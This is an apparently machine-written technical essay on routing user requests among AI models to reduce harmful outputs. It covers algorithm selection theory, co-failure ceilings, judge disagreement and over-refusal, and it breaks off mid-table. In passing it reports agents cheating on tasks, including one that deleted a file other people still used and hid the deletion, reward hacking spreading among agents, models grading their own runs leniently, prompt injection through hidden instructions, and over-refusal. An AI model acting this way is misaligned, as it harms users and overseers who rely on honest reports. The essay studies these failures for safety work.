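# Choosing the safest AI model for each request: what a router can learn from outside the models

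## The problem of choosing a model for each request

A model router is a program that decides which of several AI language models will answer a user's request. Much of the research on routers aims at better answers or lower cost, since a cheap model can often handle an easy question as well as an expensive one. A service could also route for safety. If one of its models tends to reveal too much about poisons and another too much about breaking into computers, the service could send each request to the model less likely to respond harmfully.

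Products already do a simple version of this. Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. A model that takes over in this way is called a *fallback model*. Because Anthropic chose the fallback in advance, the safeguards only have to detect whether a request looks dangerous. A full safety router chooses from a *pool* of models, so it also has to predict which of them is likely to fail on a particular request. It is still unclear how well a router can do this from outside, without seeing the models' inner workings or relying on the models' own claims about their safety.

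### Rice's formulation

The abstract problem is much older than language models. John Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a Purdue University technical report that reached print the following year, gave it its first formal statement. The modern version, as Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015), in *ASlib*, set it out for a shared library of test data, has four ingredients:

- a set of *instances*, the individual problems to solve, which arrive at random from some distribution *D*;
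- a set of *algorithms*, any of which can attempt any instance;
- a *performance measure* m(i, a), a number for how well algorithm *a* does on instance *i*, for example its running time;
- a *mapping* s, which assigns an algorithm s(i) to each instance *i*.

The problem is to find the mapping *s* with the best expected performance, E[m(i, s(i))], over instances from *D*. Researchers on constraint solvers still use this definition. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026), for example, gives it in almost the same terms.

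This becomes the router's problem when requests replace instances and models replace algorithms, which is why papers often call the router a *selector*. Some of what the definition leaves out matters more for safety than it did for Rice. Because the target is an average, a mapping can be optimal and still do terribly on a rare kind of request. It is also optimal only for *D*, so there is no guarantee of how well it will do if users start asking for different things.

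In practice, the mapping's inputs are *features*, numbers that summarise the instance. A learning program fits the mapping to a table of past results. Features take computation to produce, so Bischl and colleagues count that computation in the performance measure.

### Why selection worked for solvers

The idea has worked best for solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a logical formula or for a plan that reaches a goal. Bischl and colleagues report that at the 2014 competition for solvers of logical formulas, the best of 35 entrants solved 77% of the 300 problems. Picking the right entrant for each problem would have solved 92%. In their 2018 survey, *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues trace large gains to two conditions. The solvers must have complementary strengths, so that those that do well on some problems do poorly on others, and the problems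 must have informative features that take little computation to measure. Logical formulas suit the second condition well, since a program can count their variables and clauses with almost no computation. The best selectors in the survey closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the best single solver and perfect choice.

A pool of language models may or may not have complementary strengths. The Weisfeiler-Leman paper motivates selection with the "no free lunch" theorem, which under its assumptions rules out an algorithm that beats all others on every objective. Kerschke and colleagues consider this use of the theorem a common mistake, because it strictly applies only if arbitrary problems can turn up, and the problems people care about are far from arbitrary. They treat complementary strengths as something researchers have observed in particular sets of solvers.

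Two public contests show how much of the gap a selector can close in practice. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports scores on a scale where 0 means perfect choice and 1 means no better than always running the best single solver. The winners scored about 0.37 and 0.38, so they closed a little over 60% of the gap. But two of the eight entries in 2017 scored above 2, which is far worse than always running the best single solver. The task most like choosing an AI model was picking a machine-learning algorithm for a given data set, and there six of the eight entries closed at most 5% of the gap.

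### Replacing running time by harm

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) applies the set-up to safety. For each model *i* and request *x*, h_i(x) is 1 if the model's output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The router scores every model in the pool for the request and chooses the one with the lowest score. A model's *harm rate* is the share of requests on which a judge finds its response harmful, and the goal is to minimize the router's own harm rate.

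*Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) calls the analogy with Rice's problem "useful but incomplete". Solver researchers usually have stable features and finely graded performance data. A router for language models has to work from the meaning of a text, its scores are coarse and often tied, and the choice of models in the pool can matter more than anything the router does. The paper studies routing for accuracy, and routing for safety adds further difficulties.

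Measuring harm requires judgement, while measuring a solver's running time requires only a clock. In Bhatti and Vaddina's work, nearly every harm figure comes from an automated judge, a program that reads the response. On HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests, they count a response as harmful if either of two published judges rates it so. Any errors in those ratings enter the table from which the router learns. The need for judgement also limits the benefit of running every model at once. Solver users with enough computers can skip selection by running every solver and stopping when one finishes. Kerschke and colleagues note that the waiting time is then very close to that of perfect selection. A service that ran every model would still have to decide which response was safe to show.

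Harmful responses are also rare, at least on the standard tests. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, put the mean score on widely used safety tests at 97.5% in one evaluation framework and at 99% or more in another. This makes it hard to tell which of two models is safer. Suppose one model responds harmfully to 1% of requests and another to 0.5%. A test of a thousand requests will catch about ten failures by the first model and five by the second. If the models fail independently, chance will tie or reverse their order in roughly one such test in eight. Harmful responses are much more common when users try to elicit them. On the HELM requests of this kind that Bhatti and Vaddina use, a model picked at random from their 44 responds harmfully about a third of the time.

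A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, whereas a solver that gives up on every problem comes last. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, counts refusals as non-harmful, so it has to report separately how often a model produces something safe without refusing. A model can also fail by refusing a harmless request, which is called *over-refusal*. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists several test sets for over-refusal, including XSTest and OKTest, which contain safe requests that look risky.

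Models that produce less harm tend to refuse more harmless requests. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the model with the lowest harm rate among their 44 refuses harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and Deniz and colleagues found a strong link between safety and over-refusal across 24 models. In Anthropic's cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. However, Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 combines a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A router that considers only harm will still tend to choose whichever model refuses most. The sensible objective is to minimise harm while keeping usefulness above a set minimum, measured, for example, by the share of harmless requests that get a proper answer.

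### What the router can look at

The request itself is the easiest evidence to get. *Request features* are numbers that a program computes from the request's text before any model answers. They range from the text's length to a long list of coordinates that represents its meaning. For solvers, researchers have begun to automate even the design of features. In *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026), an AI agent writes a new feature-extracting program for each family of problems.

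A router can also use evidence about the models that anyone could gather from outside them. The simplest kind is records of past behaviour, which Bischl and colleagues say can be enough where an algorithm performs similarly across broad ranges of problems. *Probing features* come from quick tests, such as a short trial answer or a follow-up question. SATzilla, a well-known selector for logical formulas, gives its solvers brief test runs. A *self-report*, a model's own statement about whether its response or the request is safe, is also outside evidence. The router may treat it as one more test result, and should give it no more weight than its track record justifies.

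The models' internals may well hold useful warnings too. These include the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while it answers). But a router that needs internals can't use many of the models on the market. Of the 66 models in Lu and colleagues' pool, 36 have closed weights and another 8 have restricted ones. A router that works without internals can include any model that accepts text and returns text.

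Researchers often grade a predictor of harm by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The score means little unless we know which requests were in the test, because a router can do well by recognising familiar topics if the test requests resemble the training requests. A harder test uses *held-out categories*, which are whole kinds of request that the researchers keep out of training.

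### A worked example

Suppose a service has three models and receives three types of request. Each cell in the table shows one model's harm rate on one type of request, and the figures are invented.

| Request type | Share of traffic | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Y | 30% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Z | 20% | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| All requests | 100% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

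The *best fixed model* is the model with the lowest harm rate on the training data, and the service uses it for every request. Here it is B, at 7.6%, even though B is the best choice for fewer than a third of the requests. A router that always identifies the type correctly sends X to A, Y to B and Z to C, and its harm rate is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2%.

Real routers misread requests. Suppose this one identifies a request's type with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the two wrong types at random. Misread X requests then go to B or C, with an average harm rate of 9%. The average is 11% for misread Y requests and 17.5% for misread Z requests, which gives 11.3% across all traffic. The router's harm rate is therefore 2.2p + 11.3(1 − p), or 11.3 − 9.1p percent. It only needs a *p* above about 41% to do better than sending every request to B. Guessing among the three types gives a *p* of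 33% and a harm rate of 8.3%, which is worse than using B for everything.

A router's harm rate depends on which requests it gets wrong, not only on how many. A router that recognises every X but sends Y to C and Z to A is right on half of all requests, and its harm rate is 8.6%, worse than B's. One that recognises every Y and Z but sends X to B is also right half the time, but has a harm rate of 5.2%. Lindauer and colleagues note that the choice of solver hardly matters where all solvers do about equally well, and matters enormously where all but one fail.

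Even the router that always knows the type may not make the best possible choice, since A may fail on some requests of type X where C does not. The *perfect selector*, which papers call the oracle, is a hypothetical router that picks a harmless response whenever any model in the pool gives one. *Headroom* is the best fixed model's harm rate minus the perfect selector's, which is the most that a router could reduce the harm rate. In this example, the perfect selector's harm rate is between 0 and 2.2%, depending on how much the models' failures overlap, so the headroom is between 5.4 and 7.6 percentage points.

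Some of that headroom can be due to chance. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same request may get a harmful response one time and a harmless one the next. Suppose two identical copies of a model each have an independent 10% chance of responding harmfully to any request. If researchers record one response from each, both will be harmful only 1% of the time, and the table will show nine points of headroom even though no router could gain anything by choosing between the copies. Lindauer and colleagues had the same problem with randomised solvers. On one set of problems with a single run per solver, most selectors did no better than the best single solver. Later work found that such noise often makes perfect choice look better than it is.

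The traffic can also change. If Z grows to half of all requests and X shrinks to a fifth, B's harm rate rises to 9.7%, and C, previously the worst of the three, becomes the best at 7.1%. C is then the *hindsight-best model*, the one with the lowest harm rate on the test data. A service that chose its model on the old traffic would still be running B, so an evaluator who compares a router with C holds it to a standard that no deployer could have met by picking a single model in advance.

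All of these gains come from different models having the lowest harm rate in different rows of the table. If A had the lowest harm rate in every row, even a router that identified every request's type perfectly would send every request to A.

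## Whether models fail on different requests

A router can only help on requests where some models in the pool do better than others. Suppose two models each respond harmfully to 10% of requests. They might fail on the same requests, in which case routing can't help, or on entirely different ones, in which case a perfect router could avoid every failure. Their harm rates are the same either way, so a service also needs to know how much the failures overlap to tell whether routing is worth trying.

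### The co-failure ceiling

Let β be the share of requests on which every model in the pool fails. A router must return one of the pool's responses, so it also fails on those requests and can succeed on at most 1 − β of all requests. The same limit applies to a majority vote and to any other method that returns one model's answer.

The best fixed model's failures are of two kinds. Some are on requests where every model fails, and these make up β. The rest are on requests where another model would have succeeded, and only these give a router anything to gain. Therefore:

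headroom = failure rate of the best fixed model − β

Headroom therefore can't exceed the best fixed model's failure rate. Adding a model to the pool can lower β and can't raise it, but headroom can still shrink if the new model is a better fixed choice than any of the old ones.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β on tasks with checkable answers, using a pool of up to 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, so β was 5.2%. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, so a perfect selector could gain 11.2 percentage points. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models in a smaller pool failed on five, or 7.9%. On 130 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models got each one right, although the best single model got 15.4% wrong.

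The multiple-choice format explains much of that last result. A model can pick the right option by luck, and with dozens of models at least one usually will. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

Chen also uses the ceiling to test whether a router is worth building, which takes only a sample of requests. The builder runs every model in the pool on the sample, counts the requests on which every model fails, and calculates a lower confidence limit for β. This gives an upper limit on how much any router could gain over the best single model. If that upper limit is smaller than the cost of running a router, training one isn't worthwhile.

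### Why correlations between pairs mislead

Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs, and it is substantial. Chen reports that earlier work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models found higher correlations between models from the same provider and between more accurate models. Chen found a similar but small provider effect in a separate pool of models. On a mix of general tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families, so a service that buys from several companies gets only slightly more varied failures.

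Pairwise correlation can't determine β, though, once the pool has three or more models. Take three models that each fail on half of all requests, and suppose that any two of them fail together on a quarter, so that every pairwise correlation is zero. Here are two ways this can happen:

- On a quarter of requests all three fail, and on each remaining quarter a different model fails alone. Then β is 25%.
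- On a quarter of requests none fails, and on each remaining quarter a different pair fails. Then β is zero.

Comparing models only in pairs would show no difference between these two pools, but a perfect selector fails on a quarter of requests in one and never fails in the other.

Estimates of β based on pairwise figures tend to be too low. Chen explains this by supposing that every model fails on a small share of requests, π, and that each model fails independently with probability α on the rest. The share of requests on which all *m* models in a pool fail is then β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ. With π at 5% and α at 15%, β is 7.1% for two models and 5.0% for five, and it stays at 5.0% for larger pools. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations has no such lower limit, so its prediction keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. On the mathematics problems it predicted 2.1%,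 but Chen observed 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for pools of two, and the gap widened steadily as pools grew.

The measured gap is based on only 17 problems, and Chen puts the underestimate at 1.7 to 3.4 times. An error in the answer key would also look like a universal failure, because the grader would mark every correct model wrong. Despite both doubts, a service should measure β by counting the joint failures directly.

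Models can also start to fail together because they see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Tests of each model alone would not reveal this. If a service splits one job among several models and lets them read a shared record, their failures could overlap far more than such tests suggested.

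### What changes when failure means harm

A model can avoid harm by declining to answer, though it can't pass a mathematics test that way. If the pool includes a model that refuses everything, β for harm is zero and there is no ceiling. There is also no headroom, because the refusing model is already the best fixed model.

The ceiling matters again once the service requires useful responses. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 50 ask for something no model should provide and 950 deserve an answer. Refusing any of the 50 counts as a success, but a response to one of the 950 succeeds only if it is both harmless and helpful. If every model in the pool fails on the same 19 of the 950, β is 1.9%. The router can still keep harm at zero by refusing those 19, but then it helps with at most 98% of the legitimate requests. β therefore limits how useful the service can be while doing no harm.

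The 19 are probably requests whose useful and dangerous parts are hard to separate, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses. They could also be tasks in which an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions. Refusing the whole task would be safe, but the user wanted it done.

The best available figures on how much a router could reduce harm come from requests that mostly call for a refusal. They show how often at least one model in the pool avoided harm, which is easier than giving a good answer, and they don't measure usefulness.

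### Headroom on seven safety tests

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated headroom for pools of two models on seven sets of safety data. For each pair, they chose the fixed model using some groups of requests and measured the headroom on other groups. The groups are request categories in some sets and attack methods in the original HarmBench data. HarmBench and XSTest each appear twice because the HELM Safety project ran its own versions with different models and judges. The last column, calculated by subtraction from their figures, shows the headroom that would remain if the service knew which of the two models would do better on each batch of test requests.

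| Test set | Models × requests | Headroom (points) | Left after using the hindsight-best model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests in HELM | 44 × 393 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| HarmBench, original data | 19 × 2,210 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 × 5,694 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 × 44 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| SimpleSafetyTests in HELM | 44 × 99 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| XSTest in HELM | 44 × 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
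| XSTest, human labels | 5 × 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Headroom ranges from 8 percentage points to almost zero. In the bottom three rows, some models produced no harmful responses, so a service that picked one of them would gain nothing from a router.

On the HELM version of HarmBench, more than half of the headroom comes from having picked the worse of two fixed models. A service could recover that part by using the better model for every request. On the original HarmBench data, by contrast, nearly all of the headroom requires switching models between requests.

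These are averages over pairs of models, nearly all drawn at random, but a sensible service wouldn't choose its pool that way. The safest of HELM's 44 models responded harmfully to 3.3% of the HarmBench requests, so any pool that includes this model and uses it by default has at most 3.3 percentage points of headroom on those requests.

Bhatti and Vaddina also report harm rates for pools of several sizes on the same HELM requests, and larger pools look better at first. The fixed model here is the one that was best in hindsight. The last column shows how often every model in a pool would fail on the same request if each had the average harm rate and they failed independently.

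| Models in pool | Random choice | Hindsight-best model | Perfect selector | All fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.2% | 21.6% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 44 | 33.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% | practically 0% |

In pools of two, three and five, the models fail together more often than independent models would, so harmful responses are correlated across models, just as wrong answers are. Bhatti and Vaddina also predicted whether a model would respond harmfully to a request using only how the other 43 models had responded to it, with an AUROC of 0.80. Some requests are harder than others for almost every model to handle safely.

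With all 44 models, the perfect selector's harm rate is zero, because at least one model gave a harmless response to each of the 393 requests. This doesn't necessarily mean that a good enough router could eliminate harm on this test.

### Headroom created by chance

The zero is weak evidence for that conclusion, because we would expect it even if no model had any special strengths. If 44 models each fail a third of the time, independently, the chance that they all fail on a given request is about one in 10²¹. The perfect selector would therefore score zero on any realistic test, but a router would gain nothing, just as with the two identical copies in the earlier example.

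Assuming that models fail independently is too generous, given the correlations in the smaller pools, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The safest of the 44 models responds harmfully to 13 of the 393 requests (3.3%), and a perfect selector can improve on it only on those 13. Suppose they are so difficult that each of the other 43 models has a 90% chance of responding harmfully. The chance that all 43 do so on a given request is still only about 1%. The perfect selector would therefore find a harmless response to all 13 about 87% of the time, simply because it has so many responses to choose from.

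A pool can show headroom for three quite different reasons:

1. One model is reliably safer on a recognisable kind of request, such as questions about chemistry. A router can learn this.
2. A model has a stable quirk, so that it always mishandles one particular wording. A router could exploit this only if the same wording came up again, or if the quirk followed some pattern that its features pick up.
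3. The model's answer happened to be harmless on this run, which no router can predict.

Random errors by the judge have the same effect as random variation in the answers. If the judge wrongly passes one response in twenty, a perfect selector with 44 responses to pick from will usually be able to pick one that passed by mistake.

Repeated runs can separate the third kind of headroom from the first two. A tester records two responses from each model to each request, picks the model whose first response looks safest, and then scores that model on its second response. If the apparent advantage was luck, it disappears on the second response. Most published tables record only one response per model, so they can't be used for this check.

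Without repeated runs, researchers can compare the data with a simulated pool whose models have no special strengths. Bhatti and Vaddina built one in which each model has a single overall level of safety and each request a single level of difficulty. The same model is then the best choice for every request, and any disagreement that favours another model is chance. With all 44 models, some refused and others did not on 94.5% of requests, against 91.8% to 94.2% in the simulated pools. In pools of two, three and five models, they found no more disagreement than in the simulation. This is strong evidence that disagreement alone isn't a sign of complementary strengths. The models could still have such strengths, because the count doesn't measure whether the disagreements depend on the kind of request. Routers gained something on this data when the test requests came from familiar categories,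 so part of the headroom must be real.

Bhatti and Vaddina ran a more direct test on HarmBench, comparing 19 models across 16 methods of attack. They measured how much of the variation in results remained after accounting for each model's overall safety and each attack's overall effectiveness. The remainder reflects particular pairings, such as a generally safe model with a weakness to one attack. It was 18.5% of the variation, compared with about 6.5% in simulated data without any such pairings, so these models do have different weaknesses. On SORRY-Bench, the remainder was 20.3%, but noise alone produced around 17%, so most of that figure came from having few results for each pairing.

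Reversed rankings are even less reliable evidence that models have complementary strengths. A ranking reverses when model A is safer than B against one attack and B is safer than A against another. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that with 16 attacks and 139 tests of each, 99.2% of pairs would reverse at least once by chance if all the models were equally safe. In the real data, only 43.8% of pairs did.

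### How to read a varied set of best choices

A newer data set seems to support routing much more strongly. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 open-weight models, each with 12 different limits on response length, on 38,869 requests. About half the requests were ordinary tasks, and the rest tested nine aspects of security. A perfect selector's choices of model for each request would be as varied as if it had spread them evenly over 6 to 11 of the 12 models, depending on the kind of request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a router must choose separately for each request, because no single model is best for most requests.

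The spread of choices, however, is a poor measure of what a router could gain. On many of the security tests a response either passes or fails, so several models will often tie for best, and Zhang and colleagues don't state how their perfect selector breaks ties. If all 12 models passed every test, a selector that broke ties at random would spread its choices evenly among them, even though the headroom would be zero. The 12 length limits add to the problem because each model has 12 chances to get the top score by luck. On two of the nine security aspects, ethics and fairness, a response passes by giving the correct judgement or prediction, so differences there may reflect accuracy more than caution.

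They also report that the best fixed choice falls well short of the perfect selector on every kind of request. This gap is better evidence because ties can't produce it, though chance still can.

The most useful finding for a router is probably that models rank differently on security and on ordinary tasks. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model that Cisco built for security work, came first on security and ninth on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.5-27B came ninth on security and fourth on ordinary tasks. These rankings average over thousands of requests, so luck on individual answers is unlikely to explain such large differences. To benefit from them, a router only needs to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones, not which model is safest for each danger. Zhang and colleagues' own router, SCRouter, starts by making this distinction. A service could get much of the same benefit from one capable model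 and one cautious fallback model.

### Complementary failures or one safer model

Models can differ greatly in safety without giving a router a reason to switch between them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

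Among the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A service that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash could cut cheating by 62 percentage points by switching to GPT-6.2 Astra. But a service that already uses GPT-6.2 Astra could cut cheating on these scenarios by at most 0.8 points by adding a router, even if Gemini 3.8 Flash would honestly complete every task on which GPT-6.2 Astra cheats. A router could help much more if two models each cheated on 30% of tasks but never on the same ones. The two would look equally bad in a ranking, but a router that always chose the honest model would cut cheating from 30% to zero.

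One model can also lead on several dangers at once. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

A router that identified these three dangers perfectly, but had only these averages to compare models, would send every request to GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol is small, and the uncertainty in such scores can be large. Claude Opus 5.5's measured cheating rate is 4.1%, for example, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But if Astra and Sol are about equally safe, a router still has no reason to switch between them.

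The order does change for attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against these attacks, although Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. That looks like a real difference in strengths, and a service might use a Gemini model for agents that read untrusted web pages and an OpenAI model for those that work only on its own files. But an agent that has to pass software tests after reading advice on the web faces both dangers in one task. The router then has to decide which danger is greater, and it can't do that from separate averages for the two.

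## Where the harm labels come from and how they mislead

A router learns from a table with one row for each request and one column for each model, where each cell marks the model's response as harmful or harmless. To fill the table, researchers send a fixed list of test prompts to every model and have an automated judge, usually another language model, mark each response. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a public record from a Stanford lab, is a small example. It contains 81 models' replies to 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and a classifier marked each reply. Some marks fall between 0 and 1, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no label has to choose a cut-off.

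Those replies come from HELM Safety, which ran the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a service normally puts before a user's request). Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handles harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. A service that writes its own system prompt should record responses under that prompt rather than rely on a public table.

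The response in a cell may come from a different model than the one named at the top of its column. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, the fallback model Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks, and the company scored both models' answers together. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A router with both models in its pool needs to know which one wrote each response.

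### When judges disagree

HELM Safety publishes marks from two judges, a GPT model and a Llama model. On the HarmBench requests, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the two judges agree on 82.8% of cells. They rank the 44 models in a similar order, but they disagree about which model is safest, and only three models appear in both top fives.

The choice of judge can also change how much a good selection method appears to help. Bhatti and Vaddina picked the model with the lowest harm rate on some categories of request, then tested it on other categories. The table shows how many percentage points higher its harm rate was on those other categories than that of the model that turned out to have the lowest rate there.

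| Whose flags count as harm | Pools of 2 models | All 44 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT judge alone | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama judge alone | 4.3 | 9.2 |
| Either judge | 4.3 | 11.3 |

With all 44 models, choosing a model without hindsight loses 11.3 points when a flag from either judge counts, but 1.2 points when the GPT judge alone decides, even though the responses are the same. The judging rule therefore determines whether a fixed model chosen in advance appears to do badly or well on new kinds of request. The results for pools of two models differ much less between the two rules, so they are safer to rely on.

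Disagreement between the judges also limits how well a router can score. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that a program which predicted one judge's marks perfectly would score an AUROC of only 0.746 against the other's. If a service trains its router on one judge and audits it with the other, a mediocre score may be due to the judges' disagreement rather than a flaw in the router.

Labeling a response harmful when either judge flags it catches harm that one judge misses, but it also combines their false alarms. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, and they err on different ones. A model that gave only harmless responses would then have a measured harm rate of 6%.

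Judges are also better at some subjects than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found them unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. The language and style of a response also affected their consistency. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several judges with reference labels spot-checked by experts and found that no judge was best on every measure. When the researchers transformed the test questions, as people do to get around safeguards, judges disagreed more with the reference labels in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and harm category.

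A judge that is weak on finance still ranks the models correctly in that category if it misses the same share of every model's bad financial advice. It can mislead a router when it misses a larger share of one model's bad advice than of another's.

### Harm that the judge misses

Let *h* be a model's true harm rate, *m* the share of its harmful responses that the judge misses, and *f* the share of its harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. Then:

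measured harm rate = (1 − m)h + f(1 − h)

If there are no false alarms, this is (1 − m)h. The invented figures below show what happens when the judge misses harm at equal and unequal rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 6% |
| Measured, if the judge misses 20% of each model's harm | 8% | 4.8% |
| Measured, if it misses 60% of A's and 10% of B's | 4% | 5.4% |

If the judge misses the same share of harm from both models, both measured rates fall and the gap narrows, but B still looks safer. If it misses a large enough share of A's harm and less of B's, A looks safer, and a service that trusted the table would get a harm rate of 10% instead of 6%. This uneven error might occur if A tends to hide dangerous details in long, cautious prose while B states them plainly. When two models have similar harm rates, a smaller difference in the judge's errors can reverse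 their order. For example, true rates of 5% and 4.5% switch order if the judge misses 20% of the first model's harm and 10% of the second's.

A router is especially vulnerable to such errors because it favours a model with a low measured harm rate, even when the rate is low because the judge missed the model's failures.

Real judges miss a noticeable share of harmful responses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had passed. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The paper reports a 9.6% miss rate because it divides the 26 by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. The judge also wrongly flagged 10 of the roughly 75 harmless responses.

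*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 200 responses. The best judge agreed with the human labels 93% of the time and tended to under-report harm, which made the differences between training methods look smaller than they were. Simpler tools can do far worse. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a program that searched for telltale phrases labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of those that were.

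People can estimate *m* by reading responses that the judge passed, but this is slow when harm is rare. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 50 of 1,000 requests and the judge misses 10 of those responses. The 10 are among the 960 that passed, so someone who reads 100 of the 960 will find about one. Finding enough to compare two models' miss rates could take thousands of readings. Starting with responses on which judges disagree is more efficient, but it won't find harm that every judge misses.

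### Models that grade themselves

Sometimes the judge is also one of the models in the pool. Bhatti and Vaddina used a public set of tests in which an agent reads a file containing hidden instructions to leak data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each attack succeeded. It recorded successful attacks in 26.3% of the runs where it was the agent, compared with 57.5% for the other four models. Sonnet may resist these attacks better, or it may judge its own runs leniently, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

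If Sonnet actually failed as often as the other models, then as the judge it must have missed over half of its own failures while catching all of theirs. It did mark some attacks against itself as successful, including 88% of those using one template, but none of those using four others. Some of its advantage is therefore probably real, but a second judge would have to mark the same runs to show how much.

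There is good reason to suspect that models judge their own work somewhat leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer when they believe they took it than when they see the same action described neutrally. The bias was strongest for actions they had just generated. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied only a label marking a proposal as the judge's own work or someone else's, without naming an author. GPT-5.5 lowered its average score by 0.34 when the proposal was labeled as someone else's and hardly changed it when the proposal was labeled as its own. However, the gaps in scores before labels were added came from differences in the proposals' quality and the judges' severity, so a model that rates its own work higher may have done better work.

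Hiding a response's author from the judge is easy and should help, though a model may still recognise its own writing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* avoided the problem by using a judge from a company with no model in the test. A second judge, from another company, then re-marked 250 of the responses, and a person labelled 185 without seeing the first judge's marks. The person and the first judge agreed closely, scoring 0.86 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A service that buys models from every large provider has no neutral judge, but it can at least have each response marked by a judge from a different company.

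### A floor on usefulness

Even a perfect judge of harm will rate a refusal as completely safe. The lowest-harm model of the 44 on HELM ranks 37th from least to most over-refusal. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes this problem for requests written in code. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful ones, which could equally mean that it recognised the danger or that it refused everything written that way. Only testing it on harmless requests in the same code could distinguish the two explanations.

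The table therefore needs a second mark in each cell, for whether the response was useful. Write h_i(x) for harm, as before, and u_i(x) for usefulness, which is 1 if model *i* gives request *x* a proper answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the router sends *x* to model s(x), the selection rule is:

minimise the average of h_s(x)(x) over all requests, while the average of u_s(x)(x) over harmless requests stays at or above a floor u_min

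Here is how the rule works for three models with invented figures.

| | Harmful responses to dangerous requests | Useful answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 70% |
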